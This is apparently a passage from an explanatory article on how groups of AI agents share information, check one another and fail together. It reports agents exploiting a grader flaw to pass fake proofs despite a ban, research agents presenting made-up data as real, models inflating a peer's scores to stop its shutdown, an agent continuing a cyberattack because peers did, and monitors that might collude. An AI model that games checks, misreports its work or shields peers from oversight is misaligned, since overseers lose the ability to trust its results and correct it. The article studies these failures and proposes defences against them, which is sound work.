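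In their experiment with 60 such orders, combining the agents' probabilities gave 44 right answers, and passing on the facts gave 60. Two of the three models had estimated every probability exactly, so better estimates could not have helped them. A more capable model might send the facts instead of a probability, but only if the form or spreadsheet has room for them.

### Reputation, courts and peer review

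People have similar weaknesses, and Anthropic argues that societies cope with them through institutions. Markets combine what many people know, and the risk of a bad reputation discourages lying. Courts discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness. In peer review, a reviewer challenges an author's claims. These institutions change incentives so that misplaced trust or doubt gets noticed, without making anyone a better judge of the truth. Anthropic says that agents so far lack an equivalent and have "no colleague who remembers them".

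*Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) describes a method that gives agents a record of how reliable each of the other agents has been, and reports nearly perfect scores for the leading models that used it. An agent with such a record could have discounted o3's claim about 93 guests because o3 had earlier invented a credit card and a phone.

Reputation would probably do less to deter false claims. A liar may stop lying if it expects to lose others' trust, but o3 apparently didn't know that its list was invented. The record also has to be accurate. A note like the one in the Village that recorded a real technical fault as a lie would damage an honest colleague's reputation.

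Peer review among agents can fail because copies of one model may miss the same mistakes. Anthropic used a version of it in a search for software vulnerabilities, in which agents reviewed one another's findings and a separate agent made the final decision.

Li and colleagues' rule that every agent must state its facts before the discussion helps groups use facts that only one agent holds, and it takes little extra work. With this rule, GPT-4.1 groups scored 96.7%, higher than Mythos 5 groups scored without such a rule, although the tasks were different. A simple procedure may therefore improve an old model's results as much as several generations of model development would.

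The procedure works when each agent has a handful of facts, but it would be impractical for an agent like HurumoAI's Kyle, with 300 pages of memory. It then helps if the agent that needs the information asks for it. Chu and Shen gave one agent a table of error codes and another the code to look up, and allowed them only 64 tokens of messages. The agents answered 74 of 100 questions correctly when the one with the table had to send entries without knowing the code, and all 100 when the other could name the code first. A smaller model from another family, Gemma, often left the code out of its question and gained nothing from asking.

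## Autumn 2026: false results in research done by groups of agents

A research agent may start from dozens of results that other agents produced, and it rarely has time to redo them. Suppose a group produces 20 results and each has a 5% chance of containing a new mistake. If the results are unrelated, about 19 of them will be right. If each relies on the one before it, the last is right only if all 20 are, and the chance of that is 0.95²⁰, or 36%.

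Agents already produce research faster than people can check it. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave swarms (large groups) of coding agents a topic, access to papers and computing tools, and an instruction to keep making progress. Within weeks the agents had written notes, paper drafts and proofs in five areas of optimization theory and physical science, and a fresh agent had reviewed each result. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they checked, but they estimate that a full review would take them months. Until that review is done, an agent that builds on this work mostly has to trust other agents' reviews.

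### Thirty-four false proofs

A Google DeepMind case study from September 2026 shows what can happen when those reviews fail. The researchers tested how 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro would collaborate on 71 mathematical conjectures. The agents had to write their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. They could post on a public board, message one another privately and read a shared library. When an automatic grader accepted a proof, the platform added it to the library and closed that problem to the other agents. The agents' instructions forbade cheating and said that the organizers would detect it and give no credit.

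The agents solved 37 problems honestly in the first 57 minutes, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. Then an agent called prover-theta found a flaw in the grader that let false proofs through, and recorded it in its memory as a breakthrough. Within 27 minutes, the grader had accepted false proofs for the remaining 34 problems, which made up 48% of those marked as solved.

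The method spread through the library, where agents that had gone to study good technique found the fake proofs, worked out how they had passed, and copied the trick into their notes. Some agents seem to have mistaken the fakes for real mathematics at first. One agent, called prover-beta, told three colleagues that they couldn't understand the proofs because "there is no math!"

| Group | Agents | Response to the flaw |
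| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploiters | 9 | Ignored the ban and used the flaw |
| Converts | 5 | Held back at first, then used it |
| Objectors | 24 | Refused to use it and protested |
| Unaware | 62 | Worked on honest proofs until no problems were left |

Of the 38 agents that knew about the flaw, 24 (63%) refused to use it. The agents all ran on the same model, although each had its own mathematical persona, so copies of a model don't always make the same choice. An informed colleague picked at random would probably have rejected a fake. But the platform never had a colleague check the work, and one willing agent was enough to close a problem.

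### Why the ban looked like a bluff

The agents that took up cheating had read that the organizers would reject any cheating, but then saw the grader accept one fake proof after another. One agent concluded that the threat "now appears to be a bluff". It was right that nobody was enforcing the ban, but the false proofs were still invalid and forbidden. The growing number of accepted fakes added little evidence, since the same faulty grader had accepted them all.

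Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472* that honest agents kept losing problems to cheating colleagues who had put in a fraction of the effort. Each problem closed after the first accepted proof, so an honest agent's work on it could all be wasted. Some hesitant agents decided that fair competition was impossible and joined in the cheating.

One objector, an agent called prover-rho, tested the flaw privately, confirmed that it worked, and warned everyone on the public board instead of using it. It also filed a bug report and then quit. Other objectors went on strike or asked the organizers to reopen the problems. Even some of the converts suggested ways to fix the grader.

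None of this stopped the false proofs. The bug reports went to a feedback channel that the researchers read only after the run. The agents had no way to dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalize whoever submitted it. They could only try to persuade one another, and most of the other agents were still working on honest proofs.

One objector, prover-phi, decided that the organizers had planted the problems to test whether agents would exploit them. The Next Web calls this a correct guess, but also says that nobody had set out to test for cheating. If nobody had, prover-phi correctly identified the fakes but was wrong about the reason for them.

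Similar cheating appeared in independent runs, so prover-theta's discovery was not a fluke. But the rule that closed each problem after one accepted proof may have made the cheating much worse. Honest agents would have had less reason to give up if the platform had let several agents solve the same problem.

### A search in which agents worked side by side

Cooperation can be very productive when one agent's mistake doesn't ruin another's work. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt to look for security vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. The agents shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each finding was new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic had agents search assigned parts of the code independently. The table gives the results for Claude Mythos Preview.

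| | Cooperating agents | Independent agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerabilities found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Found per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |
| Found in the core code per million tokens | about 4.9 | 3.2 |

The last row matters because the independent agents were told to search only the core code, while about half of the cooperating agents' findings came from elsewhere. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable within the core code. The cooperating agents' freedom to search where vulnerabilities were easier to find may therefore explain much of the difference between 266 and 21. These agents also built tools and specialized in particular kinds of vulnerability, which could have helped.

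Only 12 vulnerabilities appeared in both sets, so the cooperating agents missed 9 of the 21 that the independent agents found. The two methods together would have found more than either alone. The model also mattered, since a cooperating group running on Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 vulnerabilities.

These counts don't show how well the peer review worked, because they include only findings that the arbiter accepted, and Anthropic doesn't report how many false ones the reviewers stopped. The search was also an easy test of shared error because, as Anthropic points out, an agent that misses a bug doesn't undermine what the others find. In the mathematical library, by contrast, each accepted fake took a problem away from all the agents and showed others how to cheat.

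### Papers that left out where the data came from

Even a careful reader can miss a mistake in a finished paper. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out machine-learning research from the first idea to the written paper. They invented a puzzle that no model could have seen in training, in which a hidden rule accepts or rejects sequences of colored shapes.

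The researchers then randomly reversed 20% or 30% of the answers in the test data, so a program that had learned the rule perfectly would score about 80% or 70%. In 4 of 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97% and 100%.

The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the data or made up new data in five runs, including the four with impossible scores, and its papers sometimes didn't disclose this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs, and neither of the resulting papers disclosed it. The researchers had suspected that a system might train on the test data, but neither did.

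Shah presented these findings at a research integrity conference in Vancouver in May 2026. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* reported that such agents might not be honest. Judging by the logs, the failure seems less deliberate in at least one case. Agent Laboratory made synthetic data to speed up training or try out its program, and the paper then presented the result as if it came from the real data. o3's placeholders in the AI Village became "facts" in much the same way.

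Both systems also tended to choose the projects that looked best on the test data. Researchers are supposed to choose a method with other data and use the test data only once, at the end. Otherwise they are likely to pick a lucky result. If 20 worthless methods each have a 5% chance of looking good, at least one will look good 64% of the time.

Luo and colleagues measured this tendency by giving each system five projects to choose from, ranked by their performance on the training and validation data (the data meant for developing and choosing a method). They then swapped the test scores so that the best project had the worst test score and the worst project had the best.

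| System and project | Chosen with original test scores | Chosen with swapped test scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent Laboratory, best project | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory, worst project | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2, best project | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2, worst project | 0.0% | 49.0% |

An agent reviewer that reads only the paper is unlikely to detect these problems. When Luo and colleagues asked a Gemini 2.5 Flash model to look for four kinds of flaw, it was right about 51% of the projects from the paper alone, no better than chance. With the logs and code, it was right about 74%. They recommend that journals and conferences require authors to submit logs and code.

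Even with the logs, the model wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. Half of the projects in this test had a flaw, but if only one in ten did, more than three quarters of the model's warnings would be false alarms. Newer models may well be better auditors, but they still couldn't tell from a paper that its author had replaced the data if the paper never mentioned it.

False material is also reaching the literature that agents read. *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes a study of 2.5 million papers that found fake references in nearly 3,000 biomedical papers, probably because of AI. That is only about one paper in 800, but the article also reports a separate finding that the rate of fabricated citations in 2025 was more than 12 times the rate in 2023.

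### When agents study AI safety

Shared mistakes could be especially dangerous in research on whether AI systems are safe. Suppose agents design a safety test, run it and review the results, and all of them overlook the same way a model could cheat on it. They would agree that the model is safe, and people might not discover the mistake until they used the model.

Investigators already depend on agents for some of this work. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, helped investigate the OpenAI agents that had built their own message boards. There was so much data that its researchers had to delegate much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents".

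Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that developers and outside evaluators underestimate correlated failures. Anderson works at the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems interact. In the OpenAI incident, one agent reasoned that it should continue a cyberattack because its peers were doing it. Agents could also fail together without communicating if something in their shared environment, such as a company's code repository, affects them all. A monitor built on the same model might be affected too. Anderson therefore recommends always running monitors on a different model from the agents, ideally one from a different family.

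Some evidence suggests the danger is smaller. Anderson acknowledges that an OpenAI agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so its peers may have given it an excuse to cheat more than a new idea. Anderson also cites Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), who found that the spread of bad ideas between agents is currently easy to limit, though Anderson suspects that such experiments don't use ideas likely to spread in a real swarm. In DeepMind's mathematics test, most agents that knew about the flaw refused to exploit it, even though they ran on the same model as the ones that cheated.

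A monitor might also conceal a fault it has noticed. After the experiments in which models inflated another agent's scores to prevent its shutdown, lead author Dawn Song warned that monitors that protect their peers would undermine oversight. Critics replied that the experiment's design may explain the result better than any tendency of AI systems to cooperate, according to Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026).

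Even a monitor from a different model family may share some habits with the model it watches, such as the eagerness to please that Andon Labs saw in all its shopkeepers. Anderson also warns against relying on an extra AI grader during training. If bad behavior still earns a high reward, the agents may learn to hide it from the grader, or collude with one another to do so.

### Where the check is a computer or a laboratory

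In mathematics, a group of agents can check a proof without relying on one another's agreement. In August 2026, an unreleased Claude model started from more than 600 ideas and coordinated about 60 subagents to prove a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers. It proved that more than 66% of these zeros lie where the hypothesis places all of them, up from a previous best of about 42%. People then condensed the argument, and the proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs.

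The next month, OpenAI announced that about ten thousand of its agents had spent 88 hours producing a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Translating the proof into the proof assistant Lean and checking it took another 17 hours, according to Gusev and Bernal Neira. Lean would reject a mistaken step even if all the agents believed it was correct.

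Checking proofs by machine makes it much safer for agents to build on one another's work. *unsorry*, an open project in which a swarm of agents fills gaps in mathematical proofs, uses Lean's kernel to decide whether each proof is correct. According to Reservoir's *unsorry*, every proof added to the shared collection makes the next one easier. Unlike the chain of unchecked results, a chain of 20 checked proofs doesn't become less reliable with each link.

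Somebody still has to check that the statement in Lean means what the researchers say it means, because Lean can correctly verify a proof of the wrong theorem. Mathematicians reviewing the Navier–Stokes proof were still checking this in September. The software around Lean can also fail. DeepMind's agents wrote their proofs in Lean too, but the flaw in the grader caused it to accept 34 fake proofs.

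Most sciences have no equivalent of a proof checker. In Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), researchers say agents are making ideas easy to produce while tests remain slow and expensive, because cells still need time to grow and chemical reactions time to finish. They expect mathematics to provide some tools for other fields, but in most of those fields the gap between ideas and tests is widening.

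The same article gives an example of what laboratory tests add. Gary Peltz of Stanford University chose two existing drugs that might treat liver scarring, and Google's research agent Co-Scientist chose three. Tests on living human liver cells found no benefit from either of Peltz's drugs, but two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. The tests were needed to show that the agent had chosen better than the expert and which of its three drugs worked. A panel of agents that had read the same papers as Co-Scientist might have approved all three.

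DeepMind's researchers therefore want governments to expand access to experimental facilities and invest in automated laboratories. Until such facilities can keep up, agents in these fields will often have to judge one another's conclusions without a decisive test. People will also have to spend time checking results. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 scientists in which 46% of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

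### Juries for a shared library

After the mathematics test, DeepMind's researchers argued that fixing a grader's flaws one by one would never end, because agents would keep looking for the next one. They drew on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries. Successful communities often have penalties that increase with repeated offenses and ways to settle disputes. The researchers proposed similar rules for agents that share a library. They also wanted agents to keep open channels that people can inspect, because the objectors had discovered the trick through the same messages and library that spread it.

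A better grader would still have been the simplest protection here, because it would have kept all 34 fakes out of the library. Rules for removing bad results matter more when a grader has an undiscovered flaw or when no reliable grader exists.

DeepMind tested such rules in a follow-up paper posted on 4 December 2026, with 100 agents and the same number of conjectures. It ran more than 200 simulations, mostly with newer Gemini 4 models. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* (2026) reports that 44% to 50% of proofs were fraudulent when agents had no way to enforce the rules. When agents could enforce them, they retracted every fake and expelled every offender without punishing an honest agent, though nobody had specifically told them to police one another. The newer models evidently needed these powers as much as the objectors in the first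 test had.

The system broke down when dishonest agents formed a coalition of about half the group. They could then take over the juries and use them to remove honest agents. Some arithmetic shows why the size of the coalition matters so much. Suppose the system picks jurors at random and a simple majority decides:

| Dishonest share of the group | Dishonest majority on a jury of 5 | Dishonest majority on a jury of 11 |
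| --- | --- | --- |
| 14% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 16% | 8% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

Larger juries help when dishonest agents are a minority and make no difference when the group is evenly split. When dishonest agents are a majority, larger juries do worse, as Condorcet's jury theorem implies. Expelling honest agents also increases the dishonest coalition's share of the group, which makes the next jury easier to control. In DeepMind's tests, independent juries and juries of designated "police" agents resisted takeovers better than juries of peers.

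Honest jurors who are independent of a coalition can still make correlated errors, since they could all miss the same mistake if they run on one model. DeepMind's jurors had the advantage of judging a proof that software could check, whereas a jury of agents deciding whether a drug works would have to send it to a laboratory.
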